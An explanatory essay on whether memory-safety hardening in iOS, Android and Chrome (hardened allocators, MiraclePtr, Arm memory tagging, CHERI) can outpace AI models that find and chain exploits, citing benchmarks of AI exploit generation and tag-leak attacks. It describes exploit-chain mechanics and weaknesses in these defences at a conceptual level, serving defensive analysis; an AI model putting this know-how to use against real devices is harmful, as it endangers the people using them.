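# Whether memory-safety hardening will outpace AI gains in exploit chaining

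## Exploit chains, memory safety and what it would mean for hardening to win

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only the memory its programmers meant it to use. Most operating systems and browsers are written in C and C++, which do not guarantee memory safety, and attackers exploit the resulting errors. *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem from the Morris worm of 1988 to the present, when memory errors account for most critical vulnerabilities in Android, iOS and Windows.

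Taking over a current phone or browser through memory-safety errors usually requires an exploit chain, in which each exploit gets past one barrier so that the next can run. Processor designers, operating-system makers and browser teams have spent years on hardening meant to make working chains scarce. Meanwhile, AI models have become good at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, which counteracts hardening by making the parts of a chain easier to produce.

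### Two ways to corrupt memory

A running program keeps its data in blocks of memory and finds each block through a pointer, a value that holds the block's address. Memory corruption is a program error that lets someone read or write data where the programmer did not intend.

An out-of-bounds write puts data outside the memory set aside for it. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name, and the next byte records whether that user is an administrator. If the program copies in a 17-byte name without checking the length, the last byte overwrites the administrator field, so whoever chose the name also controls that field's value.

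A use-after-free can happen without an overrun. Suppose a browser closes a tab and returns the tab's block of memory to the system, but keeps an old pointer to it. The system then gives the same block to another part of the browser, which fills it with text from a web page. When the browser next follows the old pointer, it treats the page author's text as the description of a tab, which may include the address of the code to run next. Watson and colleagues call protection against overruns "spatial safety" and protection against stale pointers "temporal safety". With either kind of bug, the attacker wants what Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes as overlapping interpretations of memory, where one part of the program stores bytes with one meaning and another part reads them with a different one.

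### Why one flaw is seldom enough

An exploit is input or code that uses a flaw to do something an attacker wants, but a single flaw rarely achieves much. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain why for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the AI company Anthropic's account of tests on one of its models. One flaw often permits just one forbidden action, such as reading kernel memory or writing to it, and neither is much use alone when all defences are on. The usual reason is address randomisation, which places code and data at unpredictable addresses. An attacker who can write anywhere therefore needs another flaw that leaks an address to know where to write. Pointer authentication, which Apple introduced with its A12 chip in 2018, adds a cryptographic signature to pointers so that the processor can reject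 forged ones.

Another defense is to isolate parts of the system from each other. Chrome handles most of what a web page can touch in sandboxes, which limit what compromised code can reach, while one central process runs outside them. It also keeps different sites in different sandboxed processes, so a hijacked page should not be able to read another site's data. As a result, according to Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox*, most Chrome exploits need at least two flaws.

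An exploit chain on a phone usually has three stages, and GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* (2021) works through all of them on Android. First, a web page exploits a flaw in the renderer, the confined process that displays pages. The attacker can now run code on the phone, but GitHub notes that this code has far fewer privileges than Chrome itself. The attacker then escapes the sandbox, in this example through a memory flaw in Chrome's payment code, and gains the privileges of an ordinary Android app. Finally, a flaw in Qualcomm's kernel code gives the attacker kernel privileges and therefore control of the device. A full chain is one that runs from first contact to running code outside every sandbox.

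An exploit chain can use more or fewer flaws than it has stages. The Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) describes a winning entry in Google's 2012 browser-hacking contest that needed six flaws to get out of Chrome's sandbox. Google Project Zero's *from chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes a use-after-free in the Linux kernel that was reachable directly from Chrome's renderer on desktop Linux. The flaw was in an obscure messaging feature that Chrome does not use but had left open to sandboxed code. An attacker who controlled the renderer could therefore get into the kernel with that one flaw, without a separate sandbox escape. Chrome has since blocked the feature.

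### Four kinds of hardening

Hardened allocators place and reuse blocks of memory in ways that make corruption less useful to an attacker. Memory tagging, a feature of Arm processors, labels memory and pointers and blocks access when the labels differ. Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects code that could corrupt memory, except in sections the programmer marks as unsafe. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which carry their own bounds and permissions and which software cannot forge.

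Hardened allocators and memory tagging are mitigations, which leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. Rust keeps most such flaws out of new code but does nothing for the old C code underneath. CHERI leaves the bugs in old C and C++ code but blocks the invalid memory access when it happens. It requires new processors and recompiled software.

### Friction and hard barriers

How well a defence holds up against AI depends on why it worked before. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make exploitation "tedious, rather than impossible" from those that impose hard barriers. Defences of the first kind add friction by making exploitation slow, fiddly or unreliable, which was good protection when every attempt took up a rare specialist's time. Language models run at large scale get through tedious steps quickly, and Carlini and colleagues warn that defences whose value comes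 mainly from friction may become considerably weaker. A hard barrier, in the strict sense, rules out a class of attack however much effort the attacker spends.

The distinction is useful, but kernel address randomisation, one of their two examples of a hard barrier, does not fit it. The other example is W^X, the rule that no region of memory may be both writable and executable. W^X does stop an attacker from writing new instructions into memory and running them, so the attacker has to use code that is already there. But the same post describes Mythos Preview getting past address randomisation with a separate read flaw, and mentions a case in which the kernel discloses an address by design. Project Zero adds that even randomisation that changes with every operation can fail against an attacker who can read memory, because the attacker can retry until the values line up. Randomisation mostly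 forces the attacker to find one more flaw, which AI has made easier.

Watson and colleagues make a distinction that seems more robust. They separate deterministic protection from protection that relies on secrets or chance, since attackers can leak or guess a secret. They note that most deployed mitigations rely on secrets or chance, and that attackers have tended to find ways past new ones within a couple of years.

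Some practitioners go further than Anthropic. According to *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, AI agents already "render tedious mitigations useless". In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a former exploit developer argues that for an agent, getting through four layers (sandboxes, kernels, hypervisors and the channels between them) just means solving the same problem repeatedly. The essay also reports that a friend at a large vendor disagrees and expects layered defences to keep exploits hard to build even once flaws are easy to find.

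There is some evidence for the stronger view. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gave agents built on two commercial models a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. They produced more than 40 exploits across six combinations of defences and goals, mostly in under an hour each, with a full run costing about $30. In the hardest case, Heelan switched on address randomisation, non-executable memory, hardware protection for return addresses and a sandbox, among other defences. One agent still succeeded, in just over three hours and for about $50. The exploits used known gaps in how real systems deploy these defences, as human exploit developers do, and none broke a defence outright. A barrier that is hard in theory may have such gaps in practice. However, QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the JavaScript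 engines in Chrome or Firefox.

### An illustrative cost model

Simple arithmetic can separate the effect of hardening from the effect of AI gains. Suppose that finding one candidate flaw and trying to exploit it costs c, and that a share p of candidates gets past the target's defences. The attacker then needs 1/p candidates on average per success, so each stage of a chain costs about c/p. The figures below are invented for illustration.

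| Situation | c | p | One stage | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10,000 | 0.1 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Better hardening | $10,000 | 0.01 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Better hardening and cheaper AI search | $1,000 | 0.01 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Hard barrier | any | 0 | no price | no price |

If hardening cuts p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by a factor of ten, the attacker's expected cost rises tenfold. AI that cuts c, the cost of each attempt, by the same factor cancels that increase. If p is zero, cheaper attempts don't help, and the attacker has to find a way around the defense.

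*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) presents a model of the same form for defenders who search their own code. The model adds up the costs of generating reports, checking them and proving that they matter, then divides the total by the number of exploitable flaws to get the cost of one flaw with proven impact. The number of exploitable flaws is the number of reports times the share that are genuine vulnerabilities times the share of those that are exploitable. The total cost per report corresponds to c, and the product of the two shares corresponds to p.

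Headlines tend to leave out how many runs or reports it took to find a vulnerability. Anthropic's search of the OpenBSD operating system took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. In an earlier search of Firefox, Pesoli and colleagues count 22 accepted vulnerabilities from 112 submitted reports, or about one in five. That count does not account for how many of the 22 an attacker could use.

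*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring p. Wang and colleagues gave AI agents 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Each flaw came with an input that triggers it, and the agent had two hours to build a working exploit. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. When the researchers re-ran those successes with defences such as address randomisation switched on, 45 and 21 remained. These are 5% and 2.3% of all the flaws, so a p of a few hundredths is plausible. The defences did not include memory tagging or CHERI, so the result does not apply to them.

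The same benchmark gives a rough idea of how fast c is changing. An older study by the research organisation RAND, cited in *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), put the median time to develop an exploit at 22 days. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged about $35 and 70 minutes per flaw, counting both successes and failures. By November 2026, *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) had tested teams of agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The more cost-effective of its two set-ups produced 18.9 exploits per $1,000, or about $53 each, compared with 4.2 per $1,000, or about $239 each, for GPT-5.5. These figures exclude the cost of finding the flaw, and a benchmark exploit is very different from a stage in a chain against a current phone, so they are better evidence for the direction of c than for its level.

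### Where the model is weak

AI can change both c and p, although the table treats c as the number AI changes and p as the number hardening changes. When Wang and colleagues turned defences on, 3 of the 54 exploits that GPT-5.4 had built with them off still worked. For its successor GPT-5.5 the figure was 21 of 120, about three times the share. If AI triples p in the third row of the table as well as cutting c, the chain costs $100,000, less than before the hardening. None of the 15 exploits built by the older Claude Opus 4.6 survived. Anyone testing with that model alone might have thought ordinary defences were impossible to bypass, so a survival rate of zero against today's attackers is weak evidence that p is zero. An argument from the design showing why no amount of effort can succeed would be stronger evidence.

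The rule of 1/p also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, but this is not so. In the ExploitGym runs, Mythos Preview solved 56 flaws that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 alone solved another 26. This suggests that a model often fails because it lacks some ability, and would fail again. An average success rate can hide this. If half of all attackers know a technique that gives them p = 0.2 and the rest have p = 0, the average is 0.1, for which the cost model gives $100,000 a stage. But the skilled attackers would pay $50,000 on average, and the others would never finish.

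At p = 0.01, an attacker needs about a hundred flaws on average for each stage, all in code reachable from the position already gained. If that code contains only forty, the attacker may run out of candidates before finding one that works, regardless of how much effort they can spend. This is one reason why shrinking the code that a sandbox exposes can matter as much as hardening it. Defenders also gain by finding and fixing flaws first, because each fix removes a candidate and may break a chain that already works.

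Adding up the costs of the stages, as the table does, is right only if the attacker can finish one stage, keep the result, and move on to the next, which is often true in exploit development. Heelan points out that the attacker can search offline, on their own copy of the target, with a quick automatic check of whether each attempt worked. If all three stages had to succeed together on every try, the table's starting point would be $30 million, at $30,000 a try and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. But multiplying the odds of separate stages can also understate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. For one kind of attack on company networks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies estimates for each phase and gets a 0.084 chance of success, while evidence on the attack as a whole pointed to 0.60. The paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question. Network attacks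 differ from exploit chains, but stages in both can share causes of success, and an attacker who is good at one stage is probably good at the next.

Finally, the model covers the price of only one route. An attacker will pay for the cheapest reliable route, and Pesoli and colleagues list stolen credentials, phishing, insiders and already public flaws among the alternatives. Suppose a hard barrier ends memory corruption at some stage, but a logic bug, a flaw in what the program permits that involves no memory corruption, would do the same job for $500,000. The stage would then cost $500,000, however perfect the barrier. Barriers also leave some flaws uncovered. Watson and colleagues say that CHERI does not cover memory that a program reads before giving it a value, or some confusions between types of data. Carlini and colleagues report an out-of-bounds write in virtual-machine software written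 in a memory-safe language. The flaw was in one of the unsafe operations that such software cannot avoid, though Mythos Preview could not turn it into a working exploit.

### Three meanings of "outpace"

Whether hardening outpaces AI depends on what one counts, and the possible measures can move in different directions in the same year.

One measure of whether hardening is winning is the price of an exploit chain against the best-protected device. Apple has this measure in mind when it says it wants to make spyware built on memory corruption immensely more expensive to develop and maintain. Chains against iPhones already cost millions of dollars, and Apple attributes their use to mercenary spyware aimed at a very small number of people. But price is an imperfect gauge of difficulty, because a rise could reflect stronger defences or just keener buyers. Pesoli and colleagues stress that the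 cost of making an exploit limits supply but does not set the price, which also depends on the buyer's needs, exclusivity, legal risk and the available substitutes.

Another is the number of working chains in existence. A buyer with $3 million can get one chain at $3 million or ten at $300,000, so this number can grow quickly as costs fall. It also depends on who can build them. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that the scarcity of elite attention has protected most software at least as much as good engineering has, because the few people who could build exploits focused on a few valuable targets. Heelan expects a group's capacity to become limited by how much text its models can process rather than how many hackers it employs. *The AIpocalypse* forecasts that exploits will become a cheap commodity. Pesoli and colleagues doubt that this will extend to the top of the market. They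 expect raw reports of flaws to get cheap, while chains that work reliably against real targets remain a separate, expensive product.

The last measure is the share of devices in use that are still exposed. Apple's strongest protection needs hardware introduced with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, so earlier iPhones lack it. Even a device with no new flaws is at risk from n-days, which are flaws whose fix is public but not installed everywhere. The fix shows attackers where to look, and Carlini and colleagues report that turning one into an exploit, which used to take days to weeks of skilled work, is now much faster and needs no human help. The number of chains hardly matters if the target is common. *Vulnerability Abundance* calculates that a single working exploit for software with half the market exposes half of all reachable machines. Phones and browsers update themselves, but *Vulnerability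 Research Is Cooked* notes that installing a fix on the routers, printers and databases in regional banks and hospitals can require someone to drive there and press a button.

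## Hardened allocators in iOS, Android and Chrome

An allocator hands out blocks of memory and takes them back when a program is done with them. Ordinary allocators quickly reuse a freed block for almost any object of about the right size. Hardened allocators restrict that reuse, mainly to make use-after-free flaws less useful to attackers. They are software that needs no new hardware, so Apple and Google could ship them to devices people already owned.

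### What an attacker gains from reused memory

Apple's *Towards the next generation of XNU memory safety*, which covers the kernel shared by iPhones, iPads and Macs, illustrates the problem with two record types. A buffer record begins with a pointer to a region of memory, while a time record begins with a number of seconds. Programs can set the number of seconds to any value, but the kernel never lets them choose the pointer in its own buffer records.

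Suppose the kernel frees a buffer record but keeps a stale pointer to it. An attack then goes through three stages:

1. The attacker gets the kernel to create time records until one occupies the freed block.
2. The attacker sets the time in that record to a chosen number, which is a legitimate request.
3. The code that holds the stale pointer treats the block as a buffer record, takes the number for an address, and reads or writes there.

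The attacker can reach any address in the kernel by changing the time and repeating. Apple admits the example is contrived, but says almost all attacks depend at some point on this kind of overlap, which it calls a type confusion.

Separating memory by type breaks the first stage. If a time record can never occupy an address that once held a buffer record, the stale pointer can only lead to another buffer record or an empty block. In *Mitigating use after free security vulnerabilities*, Hunt (2024) reduces the idea to two rules: don't reuse memory for different types, and don't mix pointers with data.

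### Apple's kalloc_type

Before iOS 14, the iPhone kernel kept small objects of different sizes apart, but not permanently. An exploit could free everything in a region, then wait for the kernel to reuse its addresses for another kind of object. In iOS 14, Apple made the kernel release the physical memory but keep the addresses reserved for the same pool of objects. Apple also moved blocks of pure data to their own range of addresses. The time record above is pure data, so it could no longer overlap a buffer record.

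kalloc_type, which followed in iOS 15, separates objects of the same size. The compiler labels each eight-byte word of a type as pointer or data, and the resulting pattern is the type's signature. Safari's IsoHeap allocator goes further and gives each participating type its own addresses, but that would waste too much memory in a kernel with some 3,500 types. Apple instead put types with the same or overlapping signatures into 1,482 groups. At every boot, the kernel distributes these groups at random among 200 zones. Objects in different zones never share an address, while objects in the same zone can.

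Apple considered computing the best fixed arrangement instead. That would have left fewer dangerous overlaps, but one exploit would have worked the same way on every device. The random version uses almost no processor time, and Apple offset the extra memory use with savings elsewhere. By the release of iOS 16, it had converted about 95% of the kernel code on its mobile platforms.

### SockPuppet against kalloc_type

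In 2019, Ned Williamson of Google Project Zero reported SockPuppet, a use-after-free in the iOS kernel's networking code. The original exploit worked almost every time. Apple later analyzed how well an attacker could exploit the flaw if it were still present in iOS 16.

The original exploit would fail because it filled the freed block with objects that iOS 16 keeps in other address ranges. An attacker would need a replacement from the 194 types in the same size class. These types form 90 signature groups spread over 11 zones, or about eight groups per zone. About seven of the other 89 groups therefore share the freed object's zone, so any one replacement type has about an 8% chance of being usable on a given boot.

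The attacker can improve the odds by preparing several replacements and picking one once the exploit is running. The table gives Apple's estimates.

| Replacement types prepared | Chance that at least one shares the zone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 10 (about all that an unprivileged attacker could use) | 59% |
| 15 | 75% |
| 26 (about all that a privileged attacker could use) | 92% |
| 30 | 95% |

AI affects only part of this defence. Fifteen replacements would mean close to 15 exploitation strategies for one flaw, which Apple called a potentially prohibitive increase in effort. Language models are good at getting through that kind of extra work. But the limits of 59% and 92% come from a shortage of suitable types, and extra work doesn't create more of them. The draw also happens on the victim's phone, so the attacker can't repeat it offline until the result is favourable.

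Still, the limits apply to one flaw on one boot. Apple assumes the attacker can find out which types share the zone. Such an attacker could wait after a bad draw and try again once the phone has restarted. At 59% per boot, the chance of at least one favorable draw in two independent boots would be about 83%.

Apple did the analysis on paper and mostly resolved doubts in the attacker's favour. But SockPuppet favoured the defence in one respect, because the freed object was alone in its signature group, which is true of only about 30% of kernel types. A randomly chosen type typically has three companions that always share its zone, and an attacker who finds a useful one can ignore the random draw. Companions are harder to exploit because their pointers and data are in matching places, but Apple expects attackers to find ways of confusing one kind of pointer with another.

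### xzone malloc in apps and services

iOS 17 brought type separation to apps and system services through a second allocator, and Apple's *xzone malloc* sets out its design. It has far fewer compartments than the kernel: one for pure data, one for objects in Apple's Objective-C language, and between one and four for everything else. With four, a given replacement type of the right size has roughly a one-in-four chance of sharing a compartment with the freed object. With one, ordinary types that contain pointers have no separation from each other beyond size. More compartments would be safer but would waste more memory.

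The assignment stays fixed until the next boot, so an attacker can't get a more favorable one by repeatedly crashing an app. xzone malloc also wipes freed blocks smaller than 1 KB and stores nearly all of its own records away from the blocks, so an overrun can't easily reach them. Browsers, some system processes and apps that opt in get a hardened version. On iPhones, this version has more compartments and uses inaccessible guard pages, placed unpredictably, to catch overruns. Apple considers the hardened version's overhead too high for default use. However, it says its secure allocators perform at least as well as the ones they replaced.

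### Android's Scudo

Scudo has been Android's default allocator since Android 11, except on some low-memory configurations. It groups small blocks by size, not by type. According to *Scudo Hardened Allocator*, documentation from the LLVM compiler project, which maintains Scudo, each block has an eight-byte header containing its size, its state and a 16-bit checksum that depends on a secret value. When a program frees a block, Scudo checks the header and reports an error if the checksum is wrong or the block is already free.

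Scudo's header check catches double frees and many overruns, but it misses a simple use-after-free, which leaves the header intact. The freed block can then be reused for any type of object in its size class. Scudo randomises where it places blocks, which makes it harder for an attacker to put a chosen object in a chosen place. It can also hold freed blocks in quarantine to delay their reuse, but this is off by default, and LLVM describes its speed and memory overhead as fairly high. Scudo also surrounds large blocks with guard pages, which made one memory flaw in Android's Rust code harmless.

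Scudo's protection depends heavily on secrets and chance. *Exploiting Android's Hardened Memory Allocator* (Mao, Boschung and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to make Scudo allocate a block at an address the attacker chooses. Newer versions of Scudo fix one, but the other relies on how Scudo handles larger blocks, and Mao and colleagues expected it to keep working. Android starts apps by copying a common parent process, so they share a memory layout and Scudo's secrets, as an article from USENIX, the computing-systems association, points out. A malicious app therefore already has information that a remote attacker would need to leak.

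### PartitionAlloc and MiraclePtr in Chrome

PartitionAlloc manages Chrome's memory outside V8, the JavaScript engine, which has its own sandbox. The allocator divides memory into partitions and size classes and never reassigns an address to a different partition or size class. Within a partition, any object of the right size can reuse a freed block. When Apple compared the allocators, Chrome's page-rendering engine used only four partitions. Google's *Stronger with every update* (July 2026) announced a further division between types that contain pointers and types that don't, which resembles the split Apple made in iOS 14.

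Some protection comes from a feature Google built for speed. PartitionAlloc gives each thread, or parallel strand of a program, its own store of recently freed blocks. An attacker who allocates objects on another thread may be unable to reclaim the freed block before the program uses it again. Esage (2026), a security researcher who spent several weeks writing exploits for Chrome, had one exploit fail because of this feature.

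MiraclePtr counts the protected pointers to each block of memory rather than separating blocks by type. If Chrome frees a block while its count is above zero, PartitionAlloc fills the block with a fixed pattern and does not reuse it until the count reaches zero. Code that follows a stale pointer to the block then reads the pattern instead of the attacker's data, and usually crashes.

Google (2024) reported that MiraclePtr crash reports had also exposed five of the six critical vulnerabilities identified in the previous year in the default set-up of Chrome's stable release. In Chrome 105, Google fixed another flaw found this way. Months later, its threat analysts caught someone exploiting it in a Chromium-based browser that had not yet shipped the fix.

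The main drawback is higher memory use, because the count adds four bytes to each block and sometimes pushes a block into a larger size class. Google measured a 5.5–8% increase for Chrome's central process on desktop computers and about 2% on Android, or at most 1–3% across all of Chrome's processes. Page-loading measures did not get worse, but a few others did, including a 1.5% slowdown in opening tabs on Android. Earlier work on PartitionAlloc had saved 10–25% of memory, which left room for the increase.

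In the same January 2024 update, Google said that MiraclePtr had neutralised 57% of 168 use-after-free reports received since its launch in 2022, compared with the 50% or so Google had expected. The count covers only platforms where MiraclePtr was active and leaves out flaws inside the sandboxed renderer, so it isn't a share of all use-after-free flaws in Chrome.

Attackers can look for flaws that MiraclePtr misses, so the 57% figure also doesn't mean 57% fewer attacks. If they draw on the same mix of flaws, they need to examine about 2.3 times as many (1/0.43) to find the same number of unprotected ones. In the cost model above, a tenfold fall in the price of each attempt would more than offset that increase.

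Neutralising 90% would raise the number tenfold. In its July 2026 update, Google aims for "up to 90%" with a companion project, MiracleObject, but only on the main thread of the process that handles graphics, where it accepts slower performance in exchange. The draft *MiracleObject* (haraken, 2023) proposed the project for stale pointers on the stack, where functions keep their local variables.

MiraclePtr's coverage has grown since the 57% figure. Chrome Security (2024) was ready to begin extending it to the renderer, with speed as the main worry. Esage's June 2026 survey of Chrome 148 lists MiraclePtr as on by default everywhere except the renderer on Android. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that PartitionAlloc now worked in Skia, a graphics library, which should allow MiraclePtr to protect Skia too. Google is also extending MiraclePtr to two other graphics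 libraries. Attackers still exploit use-after-free flaws, however. The Hacker News (2026) reported in November that the eighth Chrome zero-day exploited that year was a use-after-free in the browser's XML code.

### What allocators leave open

An allocator manages whole blocks, so it can't protect one part of a block from another. In the earlier example, the 17-byte name and the administrator field it overwrites could belong to a single record. The overrun would then stay inside one block, and neither type separation nor MiraclePtr would stop it. Overruns between neighbouring blocks in the same compartment are also a problem. Apple's allocators work at the level of 16 KB pages, which is too coarse to separate small neighbouring blocks, so Apple added memory tagging to protect them from each other.

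Type separation also allows a freed object's memory to be reused for another object of the same type. Suppose a stale pointer refers to a record of one user's permissions, and the system reuses that memory for an administrator's record. Every field still has the right type, but the program may apply the administrator's permissions to the wrong user. MiraclePtr would prevent this if it covered the stale pointer, because it would stop the system from reusing the memory.

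That example is a data-only attack, which changes a program's data without redirecting its execution. kalloc_type is weak against some other attacks of this kind because its signatures have only two main categories. Lengths, offsets and reference counts affect what a program does, but kalloc_type labels them as data, just like text that an attacker supplies. A record containing only such values goes to the less protected data range. A record with a pointer stored as an ordinary integer can go there too, unless Apple's engineers have found and marked the pointer. Apple expected attackers to use such overlaps more as the easier ones disappeared.

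### Friction, barriers and reach

kalloc_type's rule that addresses never move between zones is close to a hard barrier, because no amount of effort makes the allocator break it in normal operation. MiraclePtr's rule is similar for the pointers it covers. Esage looked for a way around MiraclePtr after it blocked one flaw, and did not find one in the time available, while several other flaws fell outside its coverage and remained exploitable. Chromium's own documentation warns developers against assuming that the protected pointers will always save them from freeing memory too early. These barriers are narrow, and an attacker can usually look for a flaw that they don't cover.

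Scudo's checksums and random placement are friction, as is most of the work of preparing many replacements against kalloc_type. AI has already done comparable work cheaply. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes a Linux exploit in which Mythos Preview turned a one-bit out-of-bounds write into full administrator control for under $1,000. Much of the difficulty lay in getting the right objects next to each other in memory. Linux does not use kalloc_type, so the exploit does not show whether AI can get past Apple's zones, but it suggests that awkward memory placement alone no longer provides much protection.

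Hardened allocators have the advantage of reaching many devices. An iPhone too old for memory tagging can still run kalloc_type and xzone malloc, and Chrome can deliver MiraclePtr in a browser update. Covering all the code on those devices takes longer, because Apple had to change allocation code across the kernel and nearly 300 extensions, and Google has had to convert pointers throughout Chrome and then in outside libraries. Compilers now reduce the manual work by automatically supplying type information for much of the code that uses xzone malloc. Google nevertheless expects protections that run alongside C++ code to bring diminishing returns within the next few years.

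## Memory tagging on Android phones

Hardened allocators control where each block of memory goes, but they don't check the program's reads and writes. With Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), the processor checks each access. MTE can therefore catch two errors that type separation misses: an overrun into a neighbouring block, and the use of a stale pointer after the memory has been reused for another object of the same type.

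### How the tags work

MTE divides memory into 16-byte pieces and gives each piece a 4-bit tag (0 to 15). When a program requests a block of memory, the allocator picks a tag, usually at random, and applies it to every piece of the block. It also stores the tag in unused upper bits of the pointer it returns. On each read or write, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag and raises a fault if they differ.

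Suppose the 16-byte user name from the earlier example fills one block, and the administrator field is in the next one. The 17th byte of an overlong name then lands on memory that probably has a different tag, in which case the processor detects the overrun. In the closed-tab example, the allocator changes the tag when the browser frees the block, but the stale pointer keeps the old tag. MTE doesn't help if the name and the administrator field belong to the same record, because the whole record has one tag.

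The processor can check tags in three modes. In synchronous mode, it checks the tag before the access takes effect, so a bad write never happens. In asynchronous mode, the access goes ahead and the processor sets a flag, which the operating system normally checks the next time the program makes a system call. Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, explain that this usually catches the error before it has effects outside the program, though shared memory is an exception. The third mode checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously, which Noh and colleagues consider less than ideal for security because writes cause most memory corruption.

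The stricter mode can be slow. Noh and colleagues ran a standard set of 12 programs on the three kinds of processor core in Google's Pixel 8 phone and on AmpereOne, an Arm server chip.

| Core | Average slowdown, asynchronous | Average slowdown, synchronous | Worst program, synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8, fastest | 8% | 56% | 6.6 times as long |
| Pixel 8, middle | 18% | 23% | 1.8 times as long |
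| Pixel 8, smallest | 8% | 14% | 1.3 times as long |
| AmpereOne | not available | 10% | 1.4 times as long |

Much of this slowdown comes from the design of particular chips. In synchronous mode, the Pixel's fastest core handles writes one at a time, which causes the worst result in the table. Ampere confirmed the cause of its chip's slowest results and told the researchers that its next generation fixes the problem. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice* also reports early tests of Apple's M5 laptop chip, which slowed by 2% on average on a newer set of programs, although one input took 29% longer. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) reports an overall slowdown of a mid-single-digit percentage for typical data-centre work.

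### The odds of guessing a tag

An attacker who doesn't know the tags has to guess. With 16 equally likely tags, a guess is right 1 time in 16, or about 6%. An exploit that needs two independent guesses succeeds 1 time in 256, or about 0.4%. If an exploit needs one guess and the attacker can make ten attempts, with new tags each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%. With synchronous checking, every failed attempt crashes the program.

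The crashes probably matter more than the extra attempts. Noh and colleagues give the example of spyware such as NSO Group's Pegasus, which can infect a phone without any action by its owner. If it repeatedly crashed an app, it could alert the victim, and the crash reports could lead the app's developer to the flaw. An attack on 100 phones, with one guess on each, would take over about six and cause a crash on the rest.

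The victim's phone assigns MTE's tags at random, as with kalloc_type's zones, so an attacker can't improve the odds of guessing them by running many AI attempts offline. This distinguishes MTE from defenses that an attacker can overcome through more work in private. Each failure on the victim's phone also risks exposing an exploit that may have cost millions of dollars and that its owner hoped to use many times.

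Some targets give attackers many chances to guess a memory tag. *Sticky Tags*, by Gorter, Kroes and colleagues, lists servers, web browsers and the Linux kernel in its default configuration as systems that can survive failed guesses. Because there are only 16 tags, an attacker can quickly guess the right one on these systems unless someone notices the failures.

Real allocators don't use all 16 tags equally. *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chrome's PartitionAlloc reserves one tag for unallocated memory, and the Linux kernel reserves one for pointers that may access anything. Reserving a tag makes an attacker slightly more likely to guess correctly among the other 15. But if an allocator reserves a tag for its own records, a pointer with an ordinary tag can never reach them.

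By default, Android's allocator, Scudo, alternates odd and even tags between neighbouring blocks, so an overrun into the next block always fails. However, this leaves only eight possible tags for each block, which roughly doubles the chance that a stale pointer's tag will match.

| Arrangement | One guess | Two guesses in a row | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 equally likely tags | 6.3% | 0.4% | 48% |
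| One tag reserved | 6.7% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Odd and even tags, stale pointer | 12.5% | 1.6% | 74% |
| Odd and even tags, overrun into next block | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The allocators also retag freed blocks differently. Scudo picks a random tag other than the block's previous one, so a stale pointer can't match the next object there but could match a later one. PartitionAlloc adds one to the tag, which makes the new tag predictable, though Kim and colleagues note that an attacker would struggle to control how often the browser frees a particular block.

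### TikTag and StickyTags

These odds assume that the attacker can't learn the tags, but two groups of researchers showed that this assumption is unsafe on real phones. Modern processors save time through speculative execution, which means running instructions before it is clear that the program needs them and discarding the results if it doesn't. A tag mismatch in discarded work doesn't crash the program, but it can affect how long later memory accesses take, and an attacker can use those timings to tell whether the tags matched. Google's Project Zero had looked for such leaks and found none.

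Gorter and colleagues found them on a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Pixel 8 Pro. Kim and colleagues, working independently on Pixel 8 phones, built complete attacks against Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, and against Android's Linux kernel. They ran each test 100 times.

| Target | Goal | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Learn one tag | 95% | 2.5 seconds |
| Chromium | Exploit an overrun | 97% | 16 seconds |
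| Chromium | Exploit a use-after-free | 95% | 22 seconds |
| Linux kernel | Learn one tag | 100% | 3.4 seconds |
| Linux kernel | Exploit a use-after-free | 97% | 6.9 seconds |

Kim and colleagues gave their attacks help that a real attacker would lack. They planted the browser flaws themselves and describe the browser results as a best case. In Chromium, they also had to clear the processor's cache by hand. For the kernel tests in the table, they changed the kernel's code slightly to make a leak reachable, which they admit was unrealistic. Still, a leak that raises the chance of success from 6% to around 95% without causing a crash removes most of the protection that depends on chance. Finding such leaks doesn't always take much skilled work, since an automated search found new variants in one to two hours with no prior knowledge of them.

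Scudo's alternating tags protect better against overruns. Kim and colleagues didn't run the overrun attack with that setting on because it would always fail. Neighbouring blocks never share a tag, so knowing the tags doesn't help the attacker.

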